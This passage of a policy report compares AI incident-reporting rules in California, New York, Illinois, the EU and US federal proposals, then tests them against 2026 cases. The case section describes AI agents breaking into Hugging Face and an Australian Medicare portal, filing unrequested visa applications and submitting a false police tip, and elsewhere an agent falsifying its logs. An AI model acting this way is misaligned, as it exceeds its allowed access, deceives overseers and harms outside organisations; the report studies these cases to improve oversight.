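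The most important change is to the deadline. A developer must report to an office in the state's Department of Financial Services within 72 hours of determining that a critical safety incident has occurred, or of learning facts "sufficient to establish a reasonable belief" that one has.

A company might argue that it can wait for its own determination because the statute doesn't add "whichever comes first", but that argument is weak. People normally have grounds to believe something before they formally determine it, so if companies could always use the later date, the words about reasonable belief would have almost no effect. The test also depends on the facts a company has learned, so a company can't avoid it by declining to draw the obvious conclusion.

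In the falsified-log example, staff might understand at noon on Monday, March 1, 2027, what the agent did, but a committee might not formally decide that the event is a critical safety incident until noon on Friday, March 12. New York's deadline would be noon on Thursday, March 4, if the facts known on March 1 were enough for a reasonable belief, or noon on Monday, March 15, if only the committee's determination counted. California's deadline would be March 16 if the company "discovered" the incident on March 1, or March 27 if discovery required the committee's decision.

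The reasonable-belief test helps when committees are slow, but it doesn't clarify what the deception clause means. A company could still claim it had no reasonable belief until its experts had determined whether the altered log showed increased catastrophic risk. That claim would be harder to defend if a written risk review had identified the monitor as an essential safeguard.

New York also gives officials more control over the schedule for summaries of internal risk assessments. The default is again every three months, but a company needs the office's agreement to use a different schedule. National Law Review's *New York RAISE Act* reports that the department's current guidance sets quarterly deadlines. The attorney general can seek up to $1 million from a large developer for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

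New York's office can write its own rules, while California's reporting provisions allow this only in limited respects. The office may consider additional reporting requirements that would help safety and transparency, including information that companies would provide after a critical safety incident. It could perhaps use this power to make companies report events that contradict their quarterly summaries. A court might not accept so large an addition, but the power is broad, and it makes New York the state most able to adopt a review-based threshold without new legislation.

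Some published descriptions of the RAISE Act are wrong, partly because the text changed so much. Berman and Oberfield (2025), in *Governor Hochul Signs Cutting-Edge AI Legislation*, mention only the reporting clock that starts when a company determines that an incident has occurred. They wrote three months before the final amendment, but a company relying on their account could miss its deadline. Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, say the law includes regular audits and guidance on when a company should not deploy a model, but the final version contains neither.

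New York's duty to report incidents covers smaller frontier developers as well as large ones, although The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* describes the law as applying to large developers. The words "materially increased catastrophic risk" belong to the statute's deception clause. Mondaq attaches them to the definition of catastrophic risk, which would make that definition circular.

### Illinois's SB 315

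Illinois became the third state with such a law when Governor J.B. Pritzker signed SB 315 on July 6, 2026, according to Morrison Foerster's *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*. The law, formally the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, uses the same four kinds of critical safety incident and the same 24-hour duty. Its penalties match New York's.

Of the three, Illinois most clearly defines when the reporting deadline starts to run. A developer must report within 72 hours of learning facts sufficient for a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred, and the law does not mention a determination. In the example of the falsified log, a company could not plausibly argue for March 15. The developer must send the report to both the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general, who can sue over a late report.

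Most of the Illinois law applies from January 1, 2027, but large developers have until January 1, 2028, to meet the requirements for a public framework and an annual independent audit, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). The statute does not postpone incident reporting or the quarterly summaries of internal risk assessments.

No other state requires these audits. The auditor checks compliance with the section of the law on frameworks, transparency reports and internal-use summaries. Incident reporting is in a different section. An auditor will probably still look at how the company identifies incidents, because the company must describe this in its framework and follow that framework. But the law does not plainly require the auditor to examine events the company decided not to report.

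Davis Wright Tremaine argues that the three laws create a de facto national standard, since the leading companies operate in all three states. For incident reporting, that standard will in practice be the strictest deadline. From January 2027, a company that must report to New York and Illinois within 72 hours will gain little from California's 15-day deadline except time to write a better report.

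All three states also let a company declare that it will comply with a federal law, regulation or guidance document instead, if the state has designated it as having equivalent or stricter requirements. New York would still require the company to send it copies of the reports at the same time as it sends them to federal officials. California would not, so its emergency office might no longer receive reports directly from companies that chose the federal standard. Illinois would accept a federal standard only if it also required independent audits of risk assessments and incident reporting.

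### The EU AI Act

According to *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide for laboratory staff published by METR, the EU's rules apply to a company that has used at least 10^25 operations to train a model deployed in the EU, unless the regulator grants a waiver. That threshold is a tenth of the one in the state laws.

Article 55 of the AI Act requires these companies to track, document and report serious incidents to the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, without undue delay. The Act defines a serious incident as an incident or malfunction of an AI system that leads, directly or indirectly, to any of the following:

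- a person's death or serious harm to a person's health
- serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure
- a breach of obligations under EU law that protect fundamental rights
- serious harm to property or the environment

One death is enough to meet the EU threshold, whether or not anyone lost control of the model. The clinic patient's death could therefore be reportable in the EU, though it probably would not be in California. Because the EU definition includes indirect harm, it does not matter that the clinic, rather than the developer, gave the patient access to the model.

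In another respect the Act is narrower than the state laws. It has no equivalent of the deception clause, so a model that falsifies its logs without causing one of the listed harms has not caused a serious incident. The definition also fits break-ins poorly. Fischer and Presta doubt that it covered the attack on Hugging Face. They add that the Commission's guidance counts cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents but is not binding. OpenAI nevertheless reported the attack to the AI Office, which found the report inadequate and began investigating the incident.

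The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, which Kodama and Chen quote, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they go on the market. A company could argue that a model it never intends to release falls outside Article 55, even if the model causes serious damage. This argument would be harder to make about a model that staff use for their daily work, but the law is less clear than in the American states, where the report form includes a question about internal use.

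### The Code of Practice

The AI Act does not define "without undue delay". The safety and security chapter of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, sets deadlines. Kodama and Chen summarise them as follows.

| Deadline for the initial report | What happened |
|---|---|
| 2 days | Critical infrastructure is seriously disrupted |
| 5 days | Cybersecurity is seriously breached, for example by the theft of model weights |
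| 10 days | Someone dies |
| 15 days | People's health or fundamental rights, property or the environment suffer serious harm |

Companies have less time to report a power cut than a death, probably because officials can still limit the damage from a failing power grid, while establishing whether a chatbot contributed to a death takes time. In each case the deadline runs from when the company becomes aware that its model was involved, which may be later than when it learns of the incident.

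The five-day category goes beyond the harms in the Act. If the foreign spy copied a model's weights and hurt nobody, a company following the Code would have to tell the AI Office within five days, while California, New York and Illinois might never hear about it. Early reporting is useful because a company can't get stolen weights back, and a warning sent only after the first injury comes too late to help much.

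The Code also requires a company to send an intermediate report at least every four weeks until it resolves the incident, and a final report within 60 days of resolving it. A company that learned of a theft of weights on June 1, reported it on June 6 and resolved the incident on July 20 would have to send an intermediate report by July 4 and a final report by September 18. The reports must analyse the root cause, describe the chain of events and set out any corrective measures. In the three states, a company can file a single short statement with no follow-up.

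This staged approach meets much of the Frontier Model Forum's objection to short deadlines, because the company has months to finish its analysis.

### When an incident reopens the European risk assessment

Companies that sign the Code assess a wider set of dangers than SB 53 requires. Kodama and Chen list weapons capabilities, cyber offence, loss of control and harmful manipulation, and SB 53 does not cover the last of these. Before releasing a model, a company gives the AI Office a Model Report explaining why the company considers the model's risks acceptable. The report also identifies reasonably foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold.

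The company must update the Model Report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this justification. The Code's examples include serious incidents and near-misses involving the model or a similar one. OpenAI's commitment to update its Model Reports follows this part of the Code.

This rule is the closest that any of the four jurisdictions comes to a review-based threshold. The company states its reasons in advance, the regulator has a copy, and an event matters because of its effect on those reasons, whether or not it causes harm. Suppose a company's Model Report relied on a filter that blocks requests for help with nerve agents, and a researcher finds a simple phrase that switches the filter off. Nobody has made a nerve agent, so there is no serious incident to report. But the company can hardly claim that its justification still holds, so it would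 have to revise the report.

Still, the Code only requires the company to update a document within a reasonable time, whereas it sets deadlines in days for reporting serious incidents. The AI Office might not learn of the broken filter until the company had completed a fresh assessment, perhaps after it had repaired the filter. The company also decides whether the damage to its justification is "material". A careful company might decide that one bypassed filter is enough, while another might point to its account bans and usage monitoring and conclude that its justification holds overall.

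A hurried risk assessment has little value, so the timing is easier to defend if it gives a company time to do the work properly. But the company could still tell the AI Office on the first day that an assessment had become necessary, just as it sends an initial report of a theft before it understands how the theft happened. The Code does not provide for such a notice after a near-miss.

The three layers of European rules also differ in legal force. The AI Act is binding law. The Code is voluntary, but a company that signs its safety chapter agrees to comply with the Act by meeting the Code's deadlines. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI are among the companies that have signed that chapter. The Commission's guidelines explain how it interprets the Act but do not add obligations.

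Article 55 applies even to companies that refuse to sign the Code. Meta declined to sign, so it must show the AI Office that it has other adequate means of complying. The guidelines suggest that companies outside the Code compare their measures with the Code's, and warn that they may receive more requests for information. Meta would still have to report a serious incident without undue delay, but it could argue about whether that meant two days or ten.

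The table compares the four sets of rules. "As in California" means that the state uses essentially the same wording.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 | EU, AI Act and Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | Death or injury from compromised weights or loss of control; harm from a catastrophic risk; deception that shows materially increased catastrophic risk | As in California | As in California | Serious harm to people, infrastructure, rights, property or the environment; the Code adds serious cybersecurity breaches |
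| Is harm needed? | Yes, except for deception | As in California | As in California | Yes under the Act; the Code also covers breaches such as stolen weights |
| Does testing count? | Yes, except deception in a test designed to elicit it | As in California | As in California | Unclear for models not yet on the market |
| Does internal use count? | Yes | Yes | Yes | Unclear for models that the company never releases |
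| Near-misses | Only through the deception clause | As in California | As in California | No incident report, but a near-miss can require an updated Model Report |
| Deadline | 15 days; 24 hours for an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | 72 hours; 24 hours for an imminent risk | "Without undue delay" under the Act; 2, 5, 10 or 15 days under the Code |
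| What starts the clock | Discovery of the incident | A determination, or facts that support a reasonable belief | Facts that support a reasonable belief | Under the Code, awareness that the model was involved |
| Link to the internal risk review | Summaries every three months; "increased" risk implies a comparison with an earlier estimate | As in California, but the office must agree to a different schedule | As in California, with audits from 2028 | An event that materially undermines the reasons for accepting a model's risks requires an updated Model Report |
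| Legal force | Binding since January 2026 | Binding from January 1, 2027 | Binding from January 1, 2027; frameworks and audits from 2028 | The Act is binding; the Code is voluntary |

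## The US federal reporting process

As of early December 2026, no federal law in force appears to require frontier developers to report AI incidents as such. Federal efforts have instead produced a voluntary pledge by six companies, a White House task force's demand that developers disclose incidents immediately, ten voluntary practices and several bills. The task force is designing a reporting process but does not appear to have published one, so outsiders cannot yet tell whether each laboratory would set its own threshold.

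### The White House Accord and its deadlines

On September 29, 2026, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the one-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its terms. Each company promises four layers of controls and audits:

1. Internal controls monitor the models' capabilities and alignment, and ensure that the models do not hack or access technical systems in unintended ways.
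2. An internal team checks that the controls work and that staff fix any problems.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses the same controls.
4. An independent committee of the board oversees the work and receives reports from the internal team and the auditor.

None of these layers requires a company to tell the government anything. If an auditor finds that a monitor misses half the violations it should catch, the auditor tells the board committee, and the committee makes sure engineers repair the monitor. The company has then kept its promise without any government official hearing about the problem.

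The Accord is not a law. It also doesn't establish a common auditor or a single testing method, as Kumari points out in *US AI accord*. Trump called the standards "morally binding" and praised the companies' "self-policing", according to CBS News' *Trump announces formation of AI "Super Intelligence Force"*. But the signatories accepted that turning the four layers into law might make sense as the technology develops.

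The commitments had no dates for two months. On December 3, after officials met the signatories, the White House announced some dates (CNA, 2026). By December 31, 2026, the companies are to form their internal teams, hire external auditors and announce a process for putting their internal controls in place. By January 31, 2027, they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls. Each company "will aim" to have its board committee meet by that date to review compliance with the Accord.

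Auditors could start work a month before the standards exist, and a board committee might review compliance with standards that staff finished the same week. This order is a little odd but tolerable for a first round. However, the first reviews will reveal little about whether the controls work. CNA's account of the meeting doesn't mention incident reporting.

### The demand for immediate disclosure

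Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force on October 4. Jay Clayton, the Director of National Intelligence, chairs it. He leads it with Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the Federal Trade Commission; Scott Kupor, who runs the government's personnel office; and Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief.

Days later, after Anthropic disclosed that its model had submitted visa applications to the State Department, the task force said developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models and move quickly to remedy any harm. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that the task force also warned it would not tolerate "delayed notification". UA.News' *US requires AI companies to report incidents*, relaying earlier coverage by Anadolu Agency and Axios, adds that the task force called disclosure a national security duty rather than a voluntary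 step. But the task force apparently did not specify a penalty or a way to monitor compliance.

A reporting duty normally requires a law, but published accounts of the demand identify none. According to The News International's *Scott Kupor reveals how the 'Super Intelligence' task force will push AI*, Kupor would rely on existing criminal and civil law and work with the Justice Department, the Federal Trade Commission and the SEC. Legal experts doubt this will be easy, because legislators did not write product liability and anti-hacking laws with AI models in mind.

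Even where those laws apply, they mostly cover the harm rather than the company's failure to report it. If an AI agent broke into a hospital's server, prosecutors might be able to bring a case over the break-in, but they would generally need a separate reporting duty to punish the company for waiting two months to disclose it. The SEC's rule on material cybersecurity incidents imposes such a duty only on public companies.

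Clayton's remarks suggest that no general duty to report exists yet, because on October 17 he gave the visa applications as an example of why the task force was considering mandatory reporting (MeriTalk, 2026). The task force had not discussed any new laws or rules at its first formal meeting two days earlier, according to Stan, who cites Bloomberg.

The demand could still have some effect, because a laboratory that wants federal contracts, or wants to avoid stricter regulation, has reasons to satisfy an official who has no formal power over it. But it would have to guess what counts as an incident and how soon "immediately" is.

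### The process Emil Michael is designing

At the October 15 meeting, the task force put Michael in charge of answering those questions. Hoefer describes Michael's assignment as designing a process for laboratories to flag breaches, hacks and other incidents to federal officials. Stan's list also includes jailbreaks. If Michael keeps them, the process will need to limit which ones count.

On November 12, Michael told the task force about progress on national standards for developers to report safety incidents and share information about cybersecurity, according to CNA. The administration's public account of the meeting did not include a reporting trigger, deadline or recipient. "National standards" might mean one threshold for all developers, or only a common form and a common place to send it, with each company deciding when to report.

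The task force has 120 days to make its recommendations. That period ends on February 1, 2027, if counted from Trump's announcement, or on February 12 if counted, as Stan does, from the adoption of the charter on October 15. Either way, the recommendations could arrive after the Accord's January deadline, by which the companies should have written their standards.

Recommendations would not create a legal duty either, and Michael seems wary of legislation. In November he warned that without a framework the public trusts, "535 legislators" might write a regulation that could kill the industry, according to The Straits Times' *US Pentagon chief tech officer says government will detail laws*. He also promised to list all the federal laws and regulations that apply to AI laboratories within a week or two. A complete list would show which of them, if any, support the October demand.

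A federal rule nearing completion will require some victims of cyberattacks to report them. It implements a 2022 law known as CIRCIA and gives companies in 16 critical sectors 72 hours to report a substantial cyber incident to CISA after they reasonably believe it has occurred. The rule is expected to take effect in early 2027, according to National Law Review's *CIRCIA Final Rule Nears Completion* (2026). MeriTalk's *CISA Updates Cyber Incident Reporting Form* (2026) reported that it was still under White House review on November 11. If a laboratory's agent broke into an electricity company, the electricity company would have to report the attack. The laboratory probably would not have to, unless it belonged to one of the 16 sectors and the incident also jeopardised its own systems.

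### Reporting in the ten federal practices

NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026), released on October 16, is the closest thing to a published federal protocol. It is mostly about controlling agents, but several of its practices affect what a company would report.

The severity criteria each company writes in advance should cover near-misses as well as control incidents. The company should rehearse its reporting procedures and open a channel for outsiders to report incidents. It should also define each agent's security boundary and intended scope of action (National Law Review, 2026). Leaders have to be satisfied with the risk before staff start or resume work. One risk assessment can cover several training runs.

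After an incident, the company should notify anyone whose systems the agent compromised, even if they were not its final target. It should meet any legal duty to report, then voluntarily report the incident to specialist centres at NIST and the NSA. These voluntary reports should focus on what the agent did without permission and why, not only on which systems it compromised. The Vanguard USA's *NIST, NSA, CISA issue voluntary SI incident practices* adds that companies should share details with the public, where appropriate, as early as feasible.

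The voluntary reports can also cover near-misses, which the agencies value because they may reveal weaknesses in a company's controls. Suppose a company's leaders approve 20 training runs based on one assessment, which states that agents can reach the internet only through a monitored gateway. During the fourth run, an engineer finds a second route that no agent has used. The leaders' approval therefore rested on a false claim, and the 16 remaining runs depend on it. If an agent could foreseeably have used the route to escape its limits, this would be a near-miss. The company could report it to NIST and the NSA, though no state law would clearly require a report.

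The practices' weak point is that they lack a common scale for severity, so for now each laboratory can in effect set its own threshold. The agencies suggest that severity depends on factors such as what the agent did and how badly it affected internal or external systems, and they say that some practices may apply only to more severe incidents. Two laboratories could therefore score the same event differently, and the one with the lower score would have less to do.

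A shared scale may come later. According to MeriTalk, NIST plans to study AI-specific reporting needs and to set up a community of organisations that would compare experiences and rehearse for incidents.

National Law Review notes that the document is expressly not legal or compliance guidance, but expects it to become a benchmark for judging whether a company behaved reasonably. If so, a company that ignored its own severity criteria could have trouble defending itself in court. This risk would encourage companies to follow their criteria, but also to keep them vague.

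### Representative Moran's AI Incident Reporting Act

Congress could replace these voluntary arrangements with a duty. The most direct attempt is the US House of Representatives' *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026), which the Republican Nathaniel Moran introduced on June 25. The Secretary of Commerce would have 180 days after enactment to designate the models and developers that could pose significant risks to national security or public safety. Those developers would have to report any of the following:

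- behaviour suggesting that a model is trying to evade oversight, deceive its operators, circumvent safeguards, resist shutdown or gain unauthorised access
- unauthorised access to a model's weights, a theft or credible attempted theft of them, or signs that the model is trying to copy them out itself
- capabilities that could materially help cyberattacks on important targets
- evidence that a model can, unprompted, greatly speed up or automate AI research, with serious implications for security or safety
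- capabilities that could materially help people obtain or use chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons
- a near-miss that the developer's own safeguards did not prevent
- anything else related to serious harm that the Secretary adds by regulation

Developers would have to report within seven days of knowing, or reasonably believing, that the activity has occurred. The Secretary could shorten this deadline and would have to require faster reports where there is an imminent or ongoing risk of serious harm. Developers would send further reports as they learned more. The maximum penalty would be $2 million, and each day of a continuing violation would count as a separate offence. The bill would also restrict the use of a company's reports against it.

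The trigger for evasive behaviour is far wider than the deception clause in the state laws. The agent that edited its own log to hide extra computing time would have deceived its operators, so its developer would have to report it whether or not the deception "materially increased" risk. Behaviour during a test is exempt only if the evaluation was designed to elicit it, the model is not yet in production, and the behaviour does not indicate what the model would do in deployment.

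The disadvantage is the number of reports. If every violation counted, a laboratory that made a million runs a week and had the invented company's rate of one violation in 10,000 runs would have about 100 violations to report each week. The bill requires the Secretary to minimise undue burden, and grouping reports by cause would be one way to do that.

For the capability triggers, it is hard to say when the seven days begin, because a capability, unlike a break-in, does not occur at a particular time. After the first high test score, staff might already reasonably believe that a model can help attackers, or they might need several weeks of checking first.

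The near-miss clause is the most interesting part for a review-based threshold. It applies if one of the listed harms was reasonably likely, would have posed a serious risk, and was prevented "only because of circumstances unrelated to the safeguards" of the developer. For example, if a user got a model to plan an attack on a water company's pumps, and the attack failed only because the company happened to have replaced the pumps a week earlier, the developer would have to report it. To apply the clause, staff have to compare what prevented the harm with the safeguards the developer relied on, which a written risk review would list.

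The near-miss clause does not cover every failed safeguard. If a company approved a model because it had three filters against requests for nerve agents, and a user got past two before the third worked, the clause would not apply because a safeguard prevented the harm. Most of the company's case for approving the model would still have failed.

The bill went to the House Energy and Commerce Committee. In July, LegiScan's *AI Incident Reporting Act* (2026) still listed one sponsor and no action beyond the referral.

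### The FRONTIER Act

The Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan introduced the more ambitious bill, the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), in the US House of Representatives on July 23 with four colleagues from both parties. It reuses the four critical safety incidents in the state laws, but unauthorised access to model weights and loss of control would count even if nobody was hurt. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a post on the forum LessWrong, notes that three of the four triggers therefore require no harm, and that the sponsors cut the general reporting deadline from 15 days in their June draft to 72 hours.

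As in Illinois, the 72-hour period starts once the facts support a reasonable belief that an incident has occurred. The bill also keeps the states' 24-hour deadline for reporting imminent risks, and those reports go to a law enforcement agency. Other reports go to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The public could report incidents to the same office, which might help identify events that a laboratory misses.

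Neither the FRONTIER Act nor the state laws define "loss of control". This matters less in the state laws because they also require death or injury. Under the FRONTIER Act, whether a harmless event is reportable depends only on what the phrase means. One company could say that it lost control of any agent that left its permitted environment, while another could say that it kept control as long as it could still switch the agent off.

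The table applies both bills to events used as examples above, assuming that the developer and model fall within their scope.

| Event | AI Incident Reporting Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|
| A spy copies a model's weights and nobody is hurt | Reportable | Reportable |
| An agent logs in to a test server with a password it found | Probably reportable, as an attempt to gain unauthorised access | Only if it counts as loss of control |
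| An agent edits its log to hide extra computing time | Reportable, as deception of operators | Only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk or counts as loss of control |
| An engineer finds an unmonitored route to the internet that no agent has used | Only if a serious incident was likely and luck prevented it | Not reportable |
| A model in testing gives novices new, serious help with making a toxin | Reportable, if the help could pose serious risks | Not reportable as an incident |
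| A clinic patient dies after a model misreads a label | Probably not reportable | Probably not reportable |

The FRONTIER Act has more elements of a review-based threshold than Moran's bill does. Much as in New York, large developers would publish a framework and send the Under Secretary quarterly summaries of their internal-use risk assessments. The framework would have to identify their risk thresholds. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed outside verifier. If the verifier concluded that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the matter to the Secretary of Commerce, who could suspend the model's use, according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Trahan's office.

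Still, an event would not become reportable merely because it contradicted a summary or exceeded one of the developer's own thresholds. The bill allows the Under Secretary's office to require additional information in incident reports, so the office could partly address this by, for example, making developers name the statements in their last summary that the incident had disproved. This would improve the reports but would not make more events reportable. Moran's bill gives the Secretary more discretion, because the power to add new kinds of reportable activity could cover a contradicted risk review if it related to serious harm.

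The FRONTIER Act would also displace the incident-reporting laws of California, New York and Illinois, according to Trahan's office. New York would then probably lose its chance to add a review-based threshold by regulation.

LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* (2026) showed the bill in committee in September. Saxena's *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (2026) reported that month that Obernolte hoped the bill would get a hearing in November and thought Congress could combine it with related bills for a floor vote in December. A more modest proposal, described in House Science Committee Republicans' *H.R. 9333, AI Flaw Reporting and Security Enhancement Act*, would have NIST run a voluntary programme for reporting AI flaws and support a national database of them.

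### Could the Accord carry a review-based threshold?

The Accord already provides people who could operate such a threshold. For example, the invented company claims that its agent cannot log in to systems with customers' data. The company's internal controls should prevent such a login, and its internal team should notice if one happens. The auditor can check whether the logs would record it, and the board committee would hear about the failure. The company would only have to add a rule, before anyone used the agent, that it will also report the first successful login to a named federal official within 24 hours. It could include that rule in the minimum standards due on January 31.

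The Accord lacks a clear record of why a company approved a model. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) lists risk reviews among the commitments, but the four layers concern whether controls work, not which claims persuaded the leaders to accept the remaining risk. The promise that models will not access systems in unintended ways comes closest to such a claim. If any breach of it were reportable, officials would receive reports of trivial incidents, such as a model visiting a weather page it was not meant to access.

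The risk assessments in the October practices would fill this gap. A company that followed both documents would have a written review and several people to check events against it. It would still have no rule for when it must report a contradiction outside the company, and no agency would hold a dated copy of the review to compare with the report.

Michael's process could supply both a national standard and thresholds specific to each laboratory. A single rule could require every developer to report, within a fixed time, any event that disproves a reason its leaders gave for approving a model. The reportable events would then depend on each company's internal risk review. The rule would also need a threshold based on harm for events that no review mentions.

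Enforcement is harder because a company that quietly ignored a reporting rule based only on the Accord would have broken a promise but not necessarily the law. Kupor has said that auditors could report to company boards while officials keep the ability to verify compliance and pursue enforcement, according to MeriTalk's *White House AI Task Force Weighs Safety, US Competitiveness*.

For now, a large developer could bind itself to the rule by putting it in its framework under California's SB 53. The FRONTIER Act would remove that option, but it would also require large developers to comply with their published frameworks, so they could bind themselves under federal law instead. A violation could cost up to $1 million a day.

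## How the thresholds would have worked on the incidents of 2026

Five incidents from 2026 provide a rough test of these rules. In each, an AI agent in training or testing affected an outside organisation's website or computers in a way its developer had not intended. The dates matter as much as the events, because a reporting rule can only speed up what a company does after it notices a problem.

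### What happened and whom the companies told

The best-documented case is the attack on Hugging Face. The company's investigators traced about 17,600 actions by OpenAI's agents between July 9 and July 13, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI After Rogue AI Agents Hacked Hugging Face*. The agents spent about two and a half days inside Hugging Face's systems. The only customer content they reached was five datasets that seemed to relate to two hacking benchmarks, one of which OpenAI was using to test the agents.

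Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an autonomous agent had attacked it, and OpenAI said on July 21 that the agents were its own, according to *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory* (Arnold and Llerena, 2026). The paper lists the time between the breach and its detection among the questions OpenAI had yet to answer. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* reports that OpenAI also notified EU authorities, but does not give the date.

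On June 18, three weeks before the attack on Hugging Face began, an OpenAI model entered the Medicare statistics portal of Services Australia, the agency that runs the country's public health insurance. Anews' *OpenAI apologizes to Australia over unauthorized AI access to government websites* (2026) reports that the model was looking up what the government spent per person on medicines for skin conditions in Victoria. When it had trouble finding the figures, it went beyond the public pages and reached internal files, credentials and aggregate statistics. OpenAI found no evidence that it had read any individual patient's records. The company's models also got into systems at three other public bodies, including a state crime statistics bureau and a state health department.

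OpenAI found this activity in mid-August while reviewing earlier training and tests because of the Hugging Face attack. On September 10 it sent Services Australia a five-paragraph email. Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI agent, Medicare portal, and a late email* (2026), which draws on Guardian reporting, traces the agency's response. Someone at the agency read the email on September 11. The agency told the Australian Signals Directorate, which handles cybersecurity for the government, on September 15, and first asked OpenAI for details on September 22.

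Prime Minister Anthony Albanese made the breach public on September 24, and OpenAI apologised on September 29. "We also should have handled our response better," the company wrote. It said it had wanted to finish investigating to give the agencies a detailed account, but should have shared preliminary findings sooner. It promised the agencies technical support and said it would set up an Australian task force on AI and cybersecurity. Albanese replied that OpenAI had been constructive and open since the breach became public, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI apologizes for breach of Australian healthcare system* (2026).

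Much less is known about Google's case. Its model Gemini hacked three companies while an outside laboratory was testing it. Fischer and Presta write that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public, and did so only because The Wall Street Journal asked for comment. They don't give the date of the break-ins or say whether the two months began then or when Google discovered them. They also don't say whether Google told the three companies or any government.

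The last two incidents appear in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published on October 9. PJ Media's *AI Filed 20 Visa Applications. Trump’s White House Wants Answers* (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that it found most of these cases by reviewing old transcripts. The company began the review in July with its cybersecurity tests and later widened it.

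One of the cases is the 20 incomplete visa applications, none of which the State Department processed. Accounts of the dates conflict. PJ Media, citing a State Department official, puts 19 of the applications in August 2025 and one in May 2026. HuffPost Greece's *AI agent της Anthropic υπέβαλε 20 αιτήσεις για βίζα στις ΗΠΑ*, which draws on The Washington Post, puts one in May 2026 and the other 19 in August 2026. Anthropic's public report doesn't settle the dates because it doesn't name the agency.

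According to a White House statement quoted in The Business Times' *Anthropic reports new AI misbehaviour on government sites and fake police tip*, Anthropic discovered the incidents in late September. Anthropic contacted the State Department on October 8 and the Super Intelligence Force on October 9.

In the other case, Claude Haiku 4.5 was making up and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages when it came to a Philadelphia police site that collects tips about unsolved murders. At 11:27 p.m. on July 18, it submitted a false tip claiming to have seen someone "matching the description" near the scene, according to The Pulse of NH's *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder*. A spam filter stopped the tip before any investigator saw it. Anthropic discovered the tip on September 28, told the police on October 7, and met with them the next day.

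### Slow detection and slow notification

The table separates the time each company took to notice its incident from the time it then took to tell the affected organisation. It uses HuffPost Greece's dates for the visa forms and treats "mid-August" as August 15. The fourth date, the date of determination, is unknown in all five cases.

| Case | Occurrence | Detection by the company | Notification | Days before detection | Days from detection to notification |
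|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | July 9–13 | Unknown, but by July 21 | Public statement on July 21; notice to the EU on an unknown date | At most 12 | Unknown |
| OpenAI and the Medicare portal | June 18 | Mid-August | September 10, to Services Australia | About 58 | About 26 |
| Google and three companies | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown; public after nearly two months | Unknown | Unknown |
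| Anthropic and the visa forms | May and August | Late September | October 8, to the State Department | About 4–5 months for the first form, 3–9 weeks for the rest | About 8–17 |
| Anthropic and the Philadelphia police | July 18 | September 28 | October 7, to the police | 72 | 9 |

In the two cases with the best-documented dates, most of the delay came before the company knew about the incident. That period made up almost 90% of the 81 days in Philadelphia and about 70% of the 84 days in Australia.

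If each company had been required to tell the affected organisation within 24 hours of detection, the Philadelphia police would have heard on September 29, eight days earlier than they did, and the total delay would have fallen from 81 days to 73. Services Australia would have heard roughly 25 days earlier, and its total delay would have fallen from 84 days to about 59. A 72-hour deadline would have shortened the delays nearly as much, by 6 days in Philadelphia and about 23 in Australia.

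California's 15-day deadline would have helped much less. Services Australia would have heard roughly 11 days sooner, but Anthropic's notice to Philadelphia would not have been due until October 13, six days after the company sent it.

These figures overstate how useful the laws would have been, because none of the laws requires reports to go to the organisation that the agent affected. A notice about the Medicare portal might have reached California's emergency office or the EU's AI Office in August without anybody passing it to the Australian government. The October federal practices call for companies to notify those whose systems an agent compromised, but compliance is voluntary.

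A lower threshold would require companies to report more of the events they know about, but, like a shorter deadline, it would not help with events they have not yet discovered. OpenAI did not learn of the Medicare breach until August, so it could not have reported the breach in June under any threshold.

Slow detection was probably the more harmful failure. If OpenAI had noticed the Medicare breach within a few days, it would have had more than two weeks to tighten its safeguards before its agents attacked Hugging Face. Instead, OpenAI discovered the breach as a result of the attack.

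Reporting could also help indirectly, because one company's report may prompt others to search their own logs for something similar, as OpenAI did after Hugging Face. A lower threshold would produce more such prompts, but a company might equally decide to search less to avoid finding reportable events.

Australia also had a delay that OpenAI was not responsible for. Services Australia checked the inbox only once a day and took 12 days after the email arrived to ask OpenAI for details. Sending the notice to a better address would probably have shortened the delay, but the agency also needed someone ready to act on the notice.

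### Which cases each threshold covers

The next table applies four thresholds to the five cases. Only the verdict on the Hugging Face attack under California's threshold is official, and the rest are interpretations. The AI Office has opened an inquiry into the same attack, but Fischer and Presta report no ruling on whether OpenAI had to report it. The table assumes that each model was large enough to fall under the laws. The federal column is also hypothetical because the agencies published their definition of a control incident on October 16, after all five incidents.

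| Case | California's SB 53 | EU "serious incident" | Federal control incident | Review-based threshold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI and Hugging Face | No (official) | Disputed | Yes | Yes, if the approval relied on the agents having no internet access |
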